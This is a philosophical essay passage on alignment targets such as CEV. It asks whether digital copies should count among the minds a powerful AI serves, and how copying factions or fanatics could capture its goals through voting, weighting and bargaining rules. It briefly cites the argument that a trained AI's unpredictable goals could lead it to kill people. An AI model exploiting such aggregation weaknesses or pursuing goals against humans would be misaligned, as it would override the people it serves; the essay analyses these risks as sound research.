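Public code helps only if the inspector that arrives is running it. Rival countries might not trust each other's inspectors, and Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AIs that enforce treaties. Two parties could build such an AI together, but this fails if one of them cannot detect a flaw that the other has hidden in it. Or the less skilled party could build the AI and the more skilled one could check it, provided the first can build one that is good enough. Cryptography may also make some activities easier to hide, so inspection might burden honest owners while determined factions avoided it.

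How much liberty inspection threatens also depends on what else the inspectors look for. Bostrom and Shulman expect that laws on wages, gambling, drugs and prostitution may all apply inside computers once most people live there. A government that installed inspectors to count copies could later tell them to search for banned books. Even if an inspector forgets everything except whether it found a crime, people are not protected from laws that define crime badly.

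Bostrom and Shulman note that a sufficiently capable AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and mistreat them, so protective rules may need to cover what an AI does only in its thoughts. A quota on new minds would miss beings created this way unless inspectors could examine those thoughts.

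## The view that new minds should count in full

Rules that keep copies out of the base would leave most future minds without a say in how a very powerful AI treats them. People who object to this may also deny that open membership corrupts the target. An AI that serves different wishes after the population changes is doing what its designers asked. Similarly, most people who will vote in Canada a century from now have not been born yet, and people don't usually consider that a corruption of Canadian elections.

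### Equal minds, equal status

The case for counting new minds in full starts from two principles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Both are about moral status, which a being has if it matters in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same status even if they came into existence in different ways.

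Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that giving a mind lower moral status only because of what it is made of would resemble racism, since the material matters no more in itself than skin color. They also point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. In their view, a being's origin matters only if it changes the mind that results. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a child to develop without a brain, the child's status would differ from other children's because it had no mind, and a child who developed that way naturally would have the same status as this one.

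On this view, a faithful emulation of a voter has the same moral status as the voter. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* goes further, concluding that we would probably owe human-grade AIs more consideration than we owe human strangers. If two minds matter equally, it seems arbitrary for an AI to serve one mind's wishes and ignore the other's.

But equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, doctors might offer a lifesaving treatment to a younger patient over an older one because the younger one will benefit more. Parents may also put their own children first without thinking that other children matter less. Bostrom and Shulman think the two principles are mainly for preventing digital minds from becoming an abused caste, and they allow that a workable political order may have to limit how the principles apply. Yudkowsky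 helped formulate both principles, yet he would start CEV with living humans only.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also warn against mistaking "mid-level" principles, which work only under certain conditions, for basic moral truths. For example, reproductive freedom and a guarantee that everyone's basic needs will be met work well together for humans, but a society could not keep both if uploads copied themselves without limit.

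Giving each person one vote may be a mid-level principle of this kind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not discuss voting, but their reasoning seems to apply. A defender of full counting would have to show that an equal say follows from moral status itself, and is not just a good arrangement for creatures who have few children.

### A say for everyone affected

One such argument comes from democratic theory, where the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the broad version he defended in 2007, which includes anyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. The main alternative is to take existing communities as given and consider only how their members should decide things. Goodin objects that nobody could then have campaigned in the name of democracy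 to give women or the working class the vote.

He concludes that, ideally, everyone in the world would vote on everything. This may seem extravagant for nation-states, but an AI that governs the whole world affects everyone in it. A copy in a data center has a stake because the AI may decide whether the copy keeps running.

Goodin does not worry about including too many people, because those with no interest in a question would vote at random and so make no difference to the result. He notes that the argument fails if their votes are not random. A billion copies made to support one cause would all vote the same way, even on questions that did not affect their own lives.

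He also holds that a sovereign people cannot bind its successors, because whatever entitles one electorate to make its own laws entitles later electorates to do the same. A fixed base conflicts with this, since the people alive at one date would make law for every later mind. But open membership does not guarantee later minds their freedom either. A faction that gained a majority could have the AI stop anyone else from creating minds, and so bind everyone who came after it.

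In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin observes that voters tend to resist extending the vote to others because that would dilute their own. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expressed hope that the middle classes, once they could vote, would help workers win the vote too. Instead, the middle classes became protective of institutions they had previously attacked. Biological humans who want to close the base may be guarding a privilege in the same way. One difference is that the workers of 1832 already existed and had not been created to win an election.

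The all-affected principle may not support equal votes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people have a say because of their interests, it is far from obvious that each should have the same say. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests.

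Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that when the duration of an experience matters morally, it should be measured by how long the experience lasts for the mind that has it. A mind running at half speed lives through half as much in a year. If its weight in an AI's count shrinks in proportion, two such minds count about as much as one at full speed. This would remove the advantage of running minds slowly to get more votes from the same hardware.

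However, weighting by interests would reward factions for building minds that care enormously about the outcome. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* imagines a Senate campaign that trains propaganda AIs to argue for its candidate. After he loses, they keep posting and ask people to fund time-travel research so they can support him in past elections. The essay asks whether silence would feel to these AIs the way suffocation feels to a human, since they were judged in training only on their arguments. If it would, their makers have given them a huge stake in one man's career, and an AI that weighted votes by interests would give them more say than ordinary voters.

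### Moret's case for every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret applies the all-affected principle to CEV. Under his alternative, Sentientist CEV, the AI would do what all present and future sentient beings, including humans, animals and digital minds, would agree that they want after idealization.

Moret compares ordinary CEV with two proposals that almost everyone would reject. One idealizes only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory builds the AI, and the other only those of men. The executive might care about everybody equally after reflection, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks that relying on the idealized goodwill of humans to protect non-humans is similar but riskier. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and they already cause immense suffering to farm animals for the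 sake of taste. He argues that we would trust a men-only CEV even less than we do now if men had treated everyone else as badly as people treat those animals.

Moret worries most about outcomes with vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they find nature beautiful, or run detailed simulations in which digital animals go through factory farming again. The AI might build parts of itself from subprograms that can suffer. Digital minds are especially at risk because they are easy to copy, their suffering can continue without anyone's intervention, and observers may not recognize it.

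Moret argues that if these minds joined the base as soon as they existed, an astronomical number of victims would want the suffering to stop, and the AI would almost certainly stop it. This protection depends on the number of victims, so a small group would get much less of it. If a million minds suffer in a population that also contains a trillion contented copies, the victims have about a millionth of the weight in a plain average. A rule against causing severe suffering would protect them however few they were.

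Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, since some chance of harming a being is worse than none. It is unclear how many existing AI systems would qualify. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that people widely agreed AI systems of the time had no moral status. By 2023, Bostrom and Shulman held that many popular theories of consciousness and moral status were compatible with some existing systems having a degree of both.

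A low bar for admission also lets a faction create votes with fewer resources. To limit this, the AI could weight each program by its probability of being sentient, so that a million programs with a 1% chance counted as 10,000 minds. A faction would still gain if each such program took less than a hundredth of the resources needed to build a clearly sentient mind.

### How newcomers would join

Moret thinks it would be disastrous for the AI to try to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts, because it could then create huge numbers of minds that are very easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. If the AI currently satisfies half of the wishes of eight billion humans and adds 800 billion of these minds, average satisfaction rises from 50% to 99.5%, even though no human is better off.

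Under Moret's rule, the AI acts at each moment on the combined wishes of the beings who exist at that moment. If its action creates new minds, they join the base before the AI decides what to do next. The idealized members know this, so Moret expects them to avoid actions that would hand control to minds whose wishes they consider worthless.

This deals with minds the AI itself would create, but Moret does not discuss rival factions that make minds to gain influence. He says the current members' wishes determine who comes into existence, which is true only if the AI controls the creation of every mind. A faction could fill a data center with copies before anyone switches the AI on, and the first count would include them all.

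The members' foresight could also work against the minds that Moret wants to include. The members might be happy to create a billion happy minds who disagree with them about art and religion, but may decide not to if every newcomer gets a full say, much as the founders in the club model turned Ada away because of how she would vote. If newcomers had a smaller say, those minds might have existed and lived well.

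Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build Sentientist CEV. An AI designed to value digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to recognize their suffering, or a mistake might make it pursue the opposite of its goal. The attempt might also provoke a backlash from people who want only humans included, and leave animals and digital minds worse off than if nobody had tried. He thinks his reasons for including all sentient beings are very strong, but accepts that these dangers could outweigh them.

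### Descendants who want other things

Hanson challenges the assumption that a change of values is a loss. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by training or natural selection. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", we cannot predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than us, so the argument implies that we would have to prevent them from existing. Hanson thinks this shows that the argument proves too much.

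He also doubts several of its premises. He thinks joy and happiness are likely to be common among minds, and that past training gives at least some evidence about what an AI will want later. He also thinks influence doesn't all have to come at the start, since there could be a long period in which people respond to how AIs behave and reward some behavior over others.

Hanson's argument in this essay supports the claim that a difference in values between generations is not enough to show that something has gone wrong. He does not make the stronger claim that founders have no right to bind their descendants, and he does not discuss an AI that counts minds. According to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, he also fears that a civilization determined to avoid drift in values might not settle other stars for a billion years, and he would rather accept some drift.

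Moret also says it would have been a tragedy if an AI had locked in the values of the ancient world or the Middle Ages. This is a good argument against freezing people's present opinions, but CEV does not do that even with a fixed base, because the founders' values can change a great deal during idealization.

Drift in an AI's target also differs from ordinary change between generations. Ancestors are usually dead by the time their descendants abandon their values, but the faction that doubles every month in the earlier example outvotes everyone else after about 20 months, when nearly all the people it outvotes are still alive. Hanson questions whether clock time matters, and suggests comparing the speed of change with the rate at which the creatures concerned experience events. Copies running a thousand times faster than humans would experience more than 1,600 years in those 20 months, while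 the humans they outvoted would experience only the 20 months.

Values have also changed historically because people heard new arguments or lived in new conditions. In the simple model, nobody is persuaded of anything, and those who hold the older values are just outnumbered.

The fact that a set of values spread doesn't show that it deserved to, just as bindweed isn't a better plant than the roses it smothers. The new majority's best claim is that its members have interests of their own, which would be equally true if their values had never spread.

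### Minds made in order to be counted

Suppose a couple creates a digital mind for company, and a political group creates an identical one to gain a vote. The two minds have the same moral status under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination. If the AI counts only the first mind, it penalizes the second for its makers' motives.

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, thinks it is wrong to create beings that we expect to harm the interests of existing people. Once such a being exists, however, it belongs to the moral community and its interests count. On this view, a group might do wrong by making a billion loyal voters, but the voters would not be at fault for existing.

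Bostrom also holds creators responsible for what their creations do, to the extent that they control what kind of beings they create. That suggests punishing the group and not its copies, but the penalty might be too small to matter. A group of 8,000 people can lose at most 8,000 votes, while its eight billion copies would keep theirs.

Someone who favors excluding the copies can agree that they are innocent. Governments sometimes refuse to pay a ransom for an innocent hostage because paying would encourage more kidnapping. Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies has a similar rationale. But excluding copies from an AI's permanent target could deny a say to most of the minds that will ever live, far more than the few hostages affected when a government refuses a ransom.

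Another of Bostrom's principles favors the copies. He says we have a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm a being who comes into existence tomorrow. An AI with a fixed base could be such a mechanism, depending on how it treats the minds outside the base.

### Care without a vote

Goodin says that the all-affected principle requires us to give a say to interests, not necessarily to people. Adults vote because they are usually the best judges of their own interests, while young children rely on guardians. Future people cannot vote in present elections, and he doubts that guardians would serve distant generations well, because we know little about them and feel little for them. He prefers to impose duties toward the future, perhaps with a commissioner who can complain when a government neglects them. He thinks a democracy that ignored these duties would be undemocratic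 even if a majority had voted to ignore them.

An AI's designers could combine a fixed base with duties of this kind. For example, they could require the AI to protect every sentient being from severe suffering, whatever the members of the base want. This would address Moret's main fear without giving factions a reason to make voters. (If protection included a share of resources, factions could still gain those by copying.)

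In ordinary politics, a strong objection to protecting people without giving them a vote is that rulers often misunderstand such people and can safely ignore them. Designers might make similar mistakes, since what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human, as Bostrom and Shulman note. But the objection is weaker here, because an AI that can idealize values can model each mind in detail. It could learn what a copy needs without letting the copy's other wishes affect the AI's goals.

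Even a well-protected mind might object that it has no influence over anything beyond its own welfare. It could live comfortably forever and have no say in whether distant planets hold forests or cities. This may be acceptable if the point of a vote is to protect the voter's interests, but not if every mind is entitled to help shape the world it lives in. Most people offered such a life would probably say that comfort doesn't make up for having no vote.

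Designers could instead count every mind in full and protect the original humans by limiting what a majority can do. Goodin argues that a majority cannot legitimately vote for torture or genocide, or wantonly neglect people's interests in life, liberty and property, because doing so would contradict the reasons for counting votes. Limits like these would still apply after copies outnumbered the humans. The humans would keep their lives but might lose their homes, since Goodin allows some redistribution of property, and they would lose most of their say over anything the limits don't cover.

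## Whether numbers decide the result under different ways of combining values

How much a majority of copies can change an AI's goals depends on how the AI combines the wishes of the minds it counts. Suppose 100 founders set up an AI to decide what to do with an island. One founder, Vera, wants all of it to be forest, and the other 99 want all of it farmed. Vera then makes 900 copies of herself, who count like anyone else and still want forest after idealization. She and her copies are now 901 of the 1,000 minds.

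| How the AI combines wishes | Vera's say before copying | Her faction's say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% of the island | 90.1% of the island |
| Random dictator | 1% chance of getting everything | 90.1% chance of getting everything |
| Majority rule | None | Everything |
| Unanimity | A veto | A veto |
| Fixed weight for each founder | 1% | 1% |

Under a random-dictator rule, the AI picks one mind by lot and obeys it. Each new copy slightly raises Vera's odds in the lottery, just as it raises her share of an average. Giving each founder a fixed weight amounts to the vote-sharing described earlier, with 901 minds splitting Vera's 1%.

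Under majority rule, the result changes suddenly: Vera's side loses by 98 votes to 99 and gets nothing if she has 97 copies, but wins by 100 to 99 and gets everything if she has 99. Her other 801 copies don't affect the result. If the other founders backed 99 different plans and the AI chose the plan with the most supporters, Vera would need only one copy.

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that always picks an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49%, the AI does so, however strongly the minority objects. Human majorities have more reason to hold back, because oppressing half a country could start a civil war, but a powerful AI might do it without loss or risk. A majority that agrees about everything is unlikely among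 ordinary people, but copies of one person could come much closer to it.

### Strength of feeling

CEV is less exposed to this, because strong wishes can outweigh more numerous weak ones. If influence were numbers multiplied by strength, each of the 99 would have to care about nine times as much as each member of Vera's faction to match it. They might care that much if they would go hungry without farms. But 900 copies of a person with strong wishes would all have strong wishes too.

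Yudkowsky also gives less weight to wishes that contradict themselves or that the AI cannot predict. A faction can meet this standard by copying its most settled member. Agreement among 900 copies mostly repeats one person's conclusion, so it is weaker evidence that a wish is widely shared than agreement among many different people. Yudkowsky wrote his definition for humans, and it counts how many individuals agree without adjusting for copies.

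The AI would also need a common scale for the strength of different minds' wishes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a person's choices show only how strong their wishes are relative to one another. If all of Vera's wishes became ten times stronger, she would make the same choices as before. Some methods therefore rescale everyone's wishes to give each mind an equal say. This stops factions from gaining influence by building minds with extremely strong wishes, but it could give a digital thermostat as much say as a person.

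Rescaling can also give narrow desires more weight. One method gives everyone's scores the same variance across the available options. Suppose there are a million options, and an ordinary person likes half and dislikes half, while Bob likes exactly one. After rescaling, the gap between Bob's favorite and everything else is about 1,000 units, while the ordinary person's gap between good and bad options is 2, so Bob can outvote almost 500 ordinary people. A powerful AI would have far more than a million options, and Cederborg concludes that someone like Bob could outvote billions. Under this method, a faction might gain more from one mind with a single narrow aim than from hundreds of ordinary copies.

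### Vetoes

If the AI acts only when everyone agrees, Vera gains nothing from her copies, because she could already block any plan by herself. But the AI may never act. Nobody on the island can get a plan approved, so the island's future depends on what would happen without the AI. If the island is already forest, Vera gets what she wants by refusing every plan.

Cederborg considers allowing only actions that leave nobody worse off, and argues that among billions of people no action qualifies, including doing nothing. For example, someone might prefer having no AI to having one that leaves heretics unpunished. That person would object to any plan that spares the heretics, and the heretics would object to any plan that punishes them.

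The designers could require more than one objector to block a plan, say any 10% of minds. Vera reaches that share after making ten copies, and can then stop the AI from limiting copying. The other founders can still block her plans until she makes her 891st copy, when their share falls below 10%. The veto delays her takeover, but it also protects her growth for most of that time.

Requiring a very large majority has a similar effect. If a plan needs 95% support, Vera must make 1,880 copies, and if it needs 99.9%, she must make 98,900. A faction that doubles every month grows from the first number to the second in less than six months.

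Yudkowsky wants the AI to be cautious about acting on distant wishes and quick to heed warnings. If there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing. But shutting down leaves nobody to restrain a faction that is still multiplying.

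Arbital describes another veto, which belongs to the people who contributed to the AI project, in proportion to their contributions. The AI first works out what everyone on Earth would want, then accepts or rejects the result as a whole according to the contributors' idealized wishes. If the result is rejected, the AI repeats the calculation, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If the new result is also rejected, the AI shuts down.

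This proposal responds to the worry that 90% of humanity might favor enslaving artificial minds. Outsiders cannot gain a larger share of the veto by copying themselves. But the contributors are supposed to reject only results that are too horrible to allow, so the veto would not stop a faction from producing a merely different future, such as an island covered in forest.

### A parliament that fears a lottery

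*Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes another way to protect minorities, although it addresses one person's moral uncertainty, not a population. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, but the option with the most votes always wins. Even a 90% bloc therefore has a reason to compromise, because it believes it could lose. Someone who gave egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% might live mostly for themselves but donate some income to research on existential risks.

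Arbital borrows this parliament as a way to combine people's wishes in CEV. Suppose the island could have farms on the plain and forest on the hills. If each side rates its own plan 100 and its opponents' plan 0, Vera and her copies each rate this compromise 92, and the other founders each rate it 50. An AI that maximized the total score would choose all forest, by 90,100 points to 87,842. In the parliament, the delegates compare the compromise with the lottery, which is worth an average of 90.1 to each member of Vera's faction and 9.9 to each of the others. Both sides prefer the compromise, so all the delegates vote for it.

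*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes the same point about moral theories, arguing that maximizing a weighted average tends to pick extreme options, while a parliament can find compromises. Numbers still matter, because they determine how good a compromise has to be for each side to accept it. When Vera was alone, the lottery was worth 1 point to her, so she would have accepted almost any offer. With 900 copies, she turns down anything worth less than 90.1 points.

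### Cederborg's objection

The lottery also gives power to people who want to hurt others, as Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. In his example, a few fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The fanatics' delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer. Since all the delegates act as though even a few votes might win, everyone else's delegates agree to a milder punishment to avoid risking the worst one.

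Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. In his version, 1% of people are trolls who want to create a hell for everyone else. Heaven scores 1, this hell −100 and nothing at all 0, so a lottery with a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. Everyone else would therefore rather let the trolls have the whole future, as long as they do no harm with it, than face the lottery. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations should not start from a random dictator.

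Copying would make such a threat much larger. If trolls are a share p of the population, the lottery is worth 1 − 101p to everyone else. When trolls are one in a million, they can extract only about a hundredth of one percent of the value of heaven. Once they are 1 in 101, they can extract all of it. A group that starts at one in a million and doubles every month reaches that share in a little over 13 months, nearly seven months before it would have a majority. If 901 of 1,000 minds were trolls, the lottery would be worth about −90, and the other 99 would accept a future nine-tenths as bad as hell to avoid it.

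If a threat is bad enough, copies are unnecessary. If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, one troll in a million could demand everything. Cederborg expects that a clever AI could think of punishments far worse than whatever the heretics agree to, so a handful of fanatics might already be enough.

According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the model's creators wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had no full definition of it. Even a good definition might not cover the fanatics, because they sincerely want the punishment and would vote for it if nobody offered them anything.

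Cederborg suggests a different rule, under which the AI ignores a wish about a particular person unless the wish expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would then have no weight, however many copies they made. The rule would be harder to apply on the island, because Vera's wish for forest is not about the other founders but would leave them without farms. Copies could still outvote everyone else on matters that concern no one in particular, such as what to do with an uninhabited planet.

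Removing the lottery would end the fanatics' advantage, but a bare majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, as in Cederborg's 51% example.

### Weight according to power

The AI could instead weight people by how much they could achieve or prevent if they refused to cooperate. A billion copies with no money, skills or weapons would then add very little. Shulman and Bostrom object that weights based on hypothetical bargaining come "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Such weights also give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power.

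The commenter on the Arbital page who questioned Yudkowsky's choice of base argues for something similar. The commenter suggests that if everyone is included to prevent a fight over the AI, designers should give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project may need.

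If values are weighted by power, the result depends mostly on resources instead of numbers, but copies can also add resources. Suppose each founder has 100 units of wealth and influence follows wealth. Vera's copies add nothing at first. But if every mind earns enough to save one unit a year, her faction owns 9,110 of the island's 20,000 units after ten years, or 46%. Cheap minds that exist only to be counted would no longer help her, so selection would look more like Hanson's labor market. If competition drove wages down to the cost of running a mind, the copies could save nothing, and influence would go to whoever owned the hardware.

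Bargaining power also includes the power to do damage. A faction whose copies could sabotage the electricity supply would be given more weight because of it, so this rule could start an arms race among people who would otherwise have no interest in weapons.

### Rules that duplicates cannot exploit

Online votes raise a similar problem, because one person can register many accounts. Researchers call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from casting extra votes. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, explain why familiar rules are not false-name-proof. Under majority rule, a voter can always win by adding enough accounts. Under a random dictator rule, one randomly chosen vote decides the result, so each extra account raises a voter's chance of deciding it.

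In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) proved exactly which rules work if it must also be impossible to gain by staying away, and if the rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. With two options, every such rule has a fixed probability, possibly zero, of ignoring the votes and flipping a fair coin. Otherwise, it chooses the option that every voter prefers, if there is one, and flips a fair coin if the voters disagree or nobody votes. With more than two options, the rule either picks one at random or draws two at random and chooses between them in the same way.

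With two options, the most responsive version always follows a unanimous vote, but it still flips a coin when 100 people want one option and a single person wants the other. On the island, Vera has a 50% chance of getting her forest whether or not she makes copies. Copying gains her nothing only because one dissenter already has so much power. With ten options, even everyone's favorite would win just one time in five, since the draw usually leaves it out.

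A short proof in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) helps explain why the rules are so weak. It assumes only that a voter never gains by repeating the same vote, which is what an exact copy would do, and never does better by staying away. Suppose a copy with Vera's preferences joins her and votes as she does. The result cannot get better by those preferences, because Vera would then gain by repeating her vote, and it cannot get worse, because the copy would then do better to stay away. Vera and the copy are never indifferent between two options, so the result has to stay the same.

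By the same reasoning, 98 of the 99 votes for farming are repeats. The rule treats 99 people who agree the same as one person with 98 copies, so a vote of 901 to 99 becomes a vote of one to one. Designers could break the tie with a coin flip or by favoring one option, for example by keeping the forest unless everyone wants farms. Favoring an option this way is the unanimity rule again, and it gives most of the power to whoever chooses the default.

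Rules can be more responsive if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose a voter gains 1 when their side wins and pays c for each vote after the first. If both options have votes, the best rule gives the option ahead by d votes a ½ + cd probability of winning, capped at 1. If c is 0.001 and Vera votes alone against 99 people, she has a 40.2% chance of winning. Making 598 copies would guarantee her the win but cost her 0.598, exactly what she would gain from the higher chance. As the number of voters grows, this rule almost always picks the option a majority prefers.

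The result depends on each voter paying for their own extra votes. If ten people who want forest split the cost of a copy, each pays a tenth of it and all ten benefit. Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive to the size of a lead. With c at 0.001, an option that leads 901 to 99 wins only 50.2% of the time. Copies are likely to form such groups, since they want the same things. If the prize is control over an AI that will shape the whole future, one more copy may cost very little in comparison, which pushes both rules closer to a coin flip.

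Letting minds bid for what they want does not solve the problem either. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an auction for two items in which each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Bob offers $100 for the pair, and Alice, who values the pair at $80, should lose. But if she poses as two people who each bid $80 for a different item, both identities win and pay $20 each, so she gets the pair for $40. Yokoo and two colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items always gives the items to the people who value them most.

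All this work assumes that the extra identities are fakes controlled by one person. If Alice invents a bidder, ignoring that bidder wrongs nobody. But Vera's copies may be people with interests of their own, so a rule that treats 901 of them as one voter needs a moral justification as well as a proof.

### When a small share is enough

Numbers matter less if one side can get nearly everything it wants from a small share. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources:

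- Humans get everything.
- The digital minds get everything.
- The digital minds get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, the 99.99% split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for ordinary humans it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich. They therefore think that, before anyone knows which side will be stronger, it makes sense to trade some chance of total victory for a better chance of this compromise.

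*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper does not explain the 90% figure. Presumably, more wealth adds little to a life that is already very comfortable, but the result depends heavily on how little. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth improves a life by the same amount, starting from a level at which life is just barely worth living. Cutting humanity's share to 0.01% removes four of these steps. Humans would keep 90% of the value only if full ownership would have put them 40 steps above that level, with 10^40 times as much wealth. At 10^20 times, they would keep 80%. The compromise looks better if people have little use for more wealth beyond some point, which may be true of many people's wishes for their own lives.

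The number of copies may hardly matter even if only one side's wants have a limit. If each of the 99 founders wanted only a small farm, and all their farms together took up 1% of the island, Vera could have forest on the rest however many copies she had. But if the founders wanted as much farmland as possible and Vera wanted as much forest as possible, any acre one side got would be a loss to the other, and who got it would depend on the rule for combining wishes.

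Some wishes are incompatible however much there is to share. A person who wants nobody anywhere to be tortured will hardly be satisfied with a peaceful 0.01% of the universe if there is torture in the rest. The commenter on the Arbital page argues that growth can satisfy people who want happy, normal lives, but that many people also care about what the world as a whole is like, and those wishes compete for resources. Copying favors such impersonal wishes, so a compromise that is easy to reach among the founders may be harder to reach among later minds.

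The compromise also has to last. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to stop one side from later trampling the other than to describe a future in which both do well. If the AI recomputes its target as the population changes, a majority that already has 99.99% of the resources can ask for the remaining 0.01%, unless the original agreement limits what later recounts can change.

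## Whether replicator values survive idealization

The AI counts what minds would want after reflection, so a faction's wish to multiply doesn't count if reflection would remove it. Its members' other values would still count. For example, a billion copies might decide on reflection that multiplying was pointless, but still agree with each other about music and prisons and outvote everyone else on both.

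### Why the wish might fade

Some minds would want copies because of a mistake. Suppose Nadia, an emulation, makes a thousand copies because she thinks she will live on in them when her own hardware fails. If she is wrong, an idealized Nadia would lose interest in copying herself. Philosophers disagree about whether she is wrong, and learning more about how emulations work might not settle it. Other minds would copy themselves only because a rival does. An AI powerful enough to carry out the target could also protect them from the rival, and their idealized selves would know this.

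Besides correcting people's beliefs, CEV models them as they would be if they were more like the people they wish they were. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he is acting out of hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition. An emulation is in a similar position if it first copied itself for wages, then came to crave more copies of itself, and is now ashamed of the craving.

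Wishes for more copies of oneself also conflict with each other. Yudkowsky suggests that the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. Suppose a thousand equal factions each want all the available hardware for their own copies. The other 999 would oppose each faction's plan, so a CEV-based AI would carry out none of them. This protection depends on the factions being similar in size, because a faction that had grown to 90% of all minds would face little opposition.

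### Why it might last

Wanting to be a better person removes a craving only if the person dislikes having it. Yudkowsky would have the AI ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it works out what that volition is. An emulation ashamed of its desire to copy itself would say no, but one proud of its many copies would say yes, and becoming more like the person it wished to be might strengthen that desire.

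More knowledge need not change a replicator's values either. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives almost the same case. Someone might value 2,000 identical, blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. That preference is coherent, and the person may have no false belief to correct.

Minds may also try to keep their desires, since a mind that stops wanting something will usually stop working toward it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines the thesis that a wide range of ends call for the same means, including preserving one's present desires. A mind cannot escape idealization by refusing to reflect, because idealization takes place in the AI's model. But a faction can choose which minds the AI will have to model.

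A faction could choose which minds to copy by testing them. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and with different methods. Suppose only one in a thousand of the faction's candidate minds would still support its cause after long reflection. The faction tests 10,000 candidates, finds about ten that do, and makes a hundred million copies of each. It copies all ten rather than just one because exact copies respond alike to the same arguments. If the AI finds an argument that the tests missed, that argument might persuade every copy of one candidate but not the copies of the other nine.

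Selection would then favor values that are stable under reflection as well as values that lead to fast copying. If two factions are equally large, and one keeps 90% of its members' support after idealization while the other keeps 10%, the first has nine times the weight of the second. Nobody has selected ordinary humans for this stability, so reflection might change their values more than it changes the values of the minds that outnumber them.

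### Whether idealized minds would agree

If all minds wanted the same things after enough reflection, it would not matter who copied fastest, because the copies would only add weight to values that everyone shared. The philosopher Michael Smith defended a view close to this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, he held that we can criticize a desire for something as an end if it fits badly with a person's other desires or is not general enough. Eccentric desires can pass these tests, so he added that a desire must not be arbitrary, which required that everybody whose desires passed the other tests would share it. He also argued that people would converge on such desires.

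Smith's requirement suggests the best argument against replicator values, though he was not writing about copies. If Nadia wants a billion copies of herself rather than a billion equally happy strangers, she has to say what is special about Nadia. "I am Nadia" explains why she has the wish, but any other mind could say the same about itself. If she drops the reference to herself, she is left wanting many happy minds to exist, whether or not they are copies of her.

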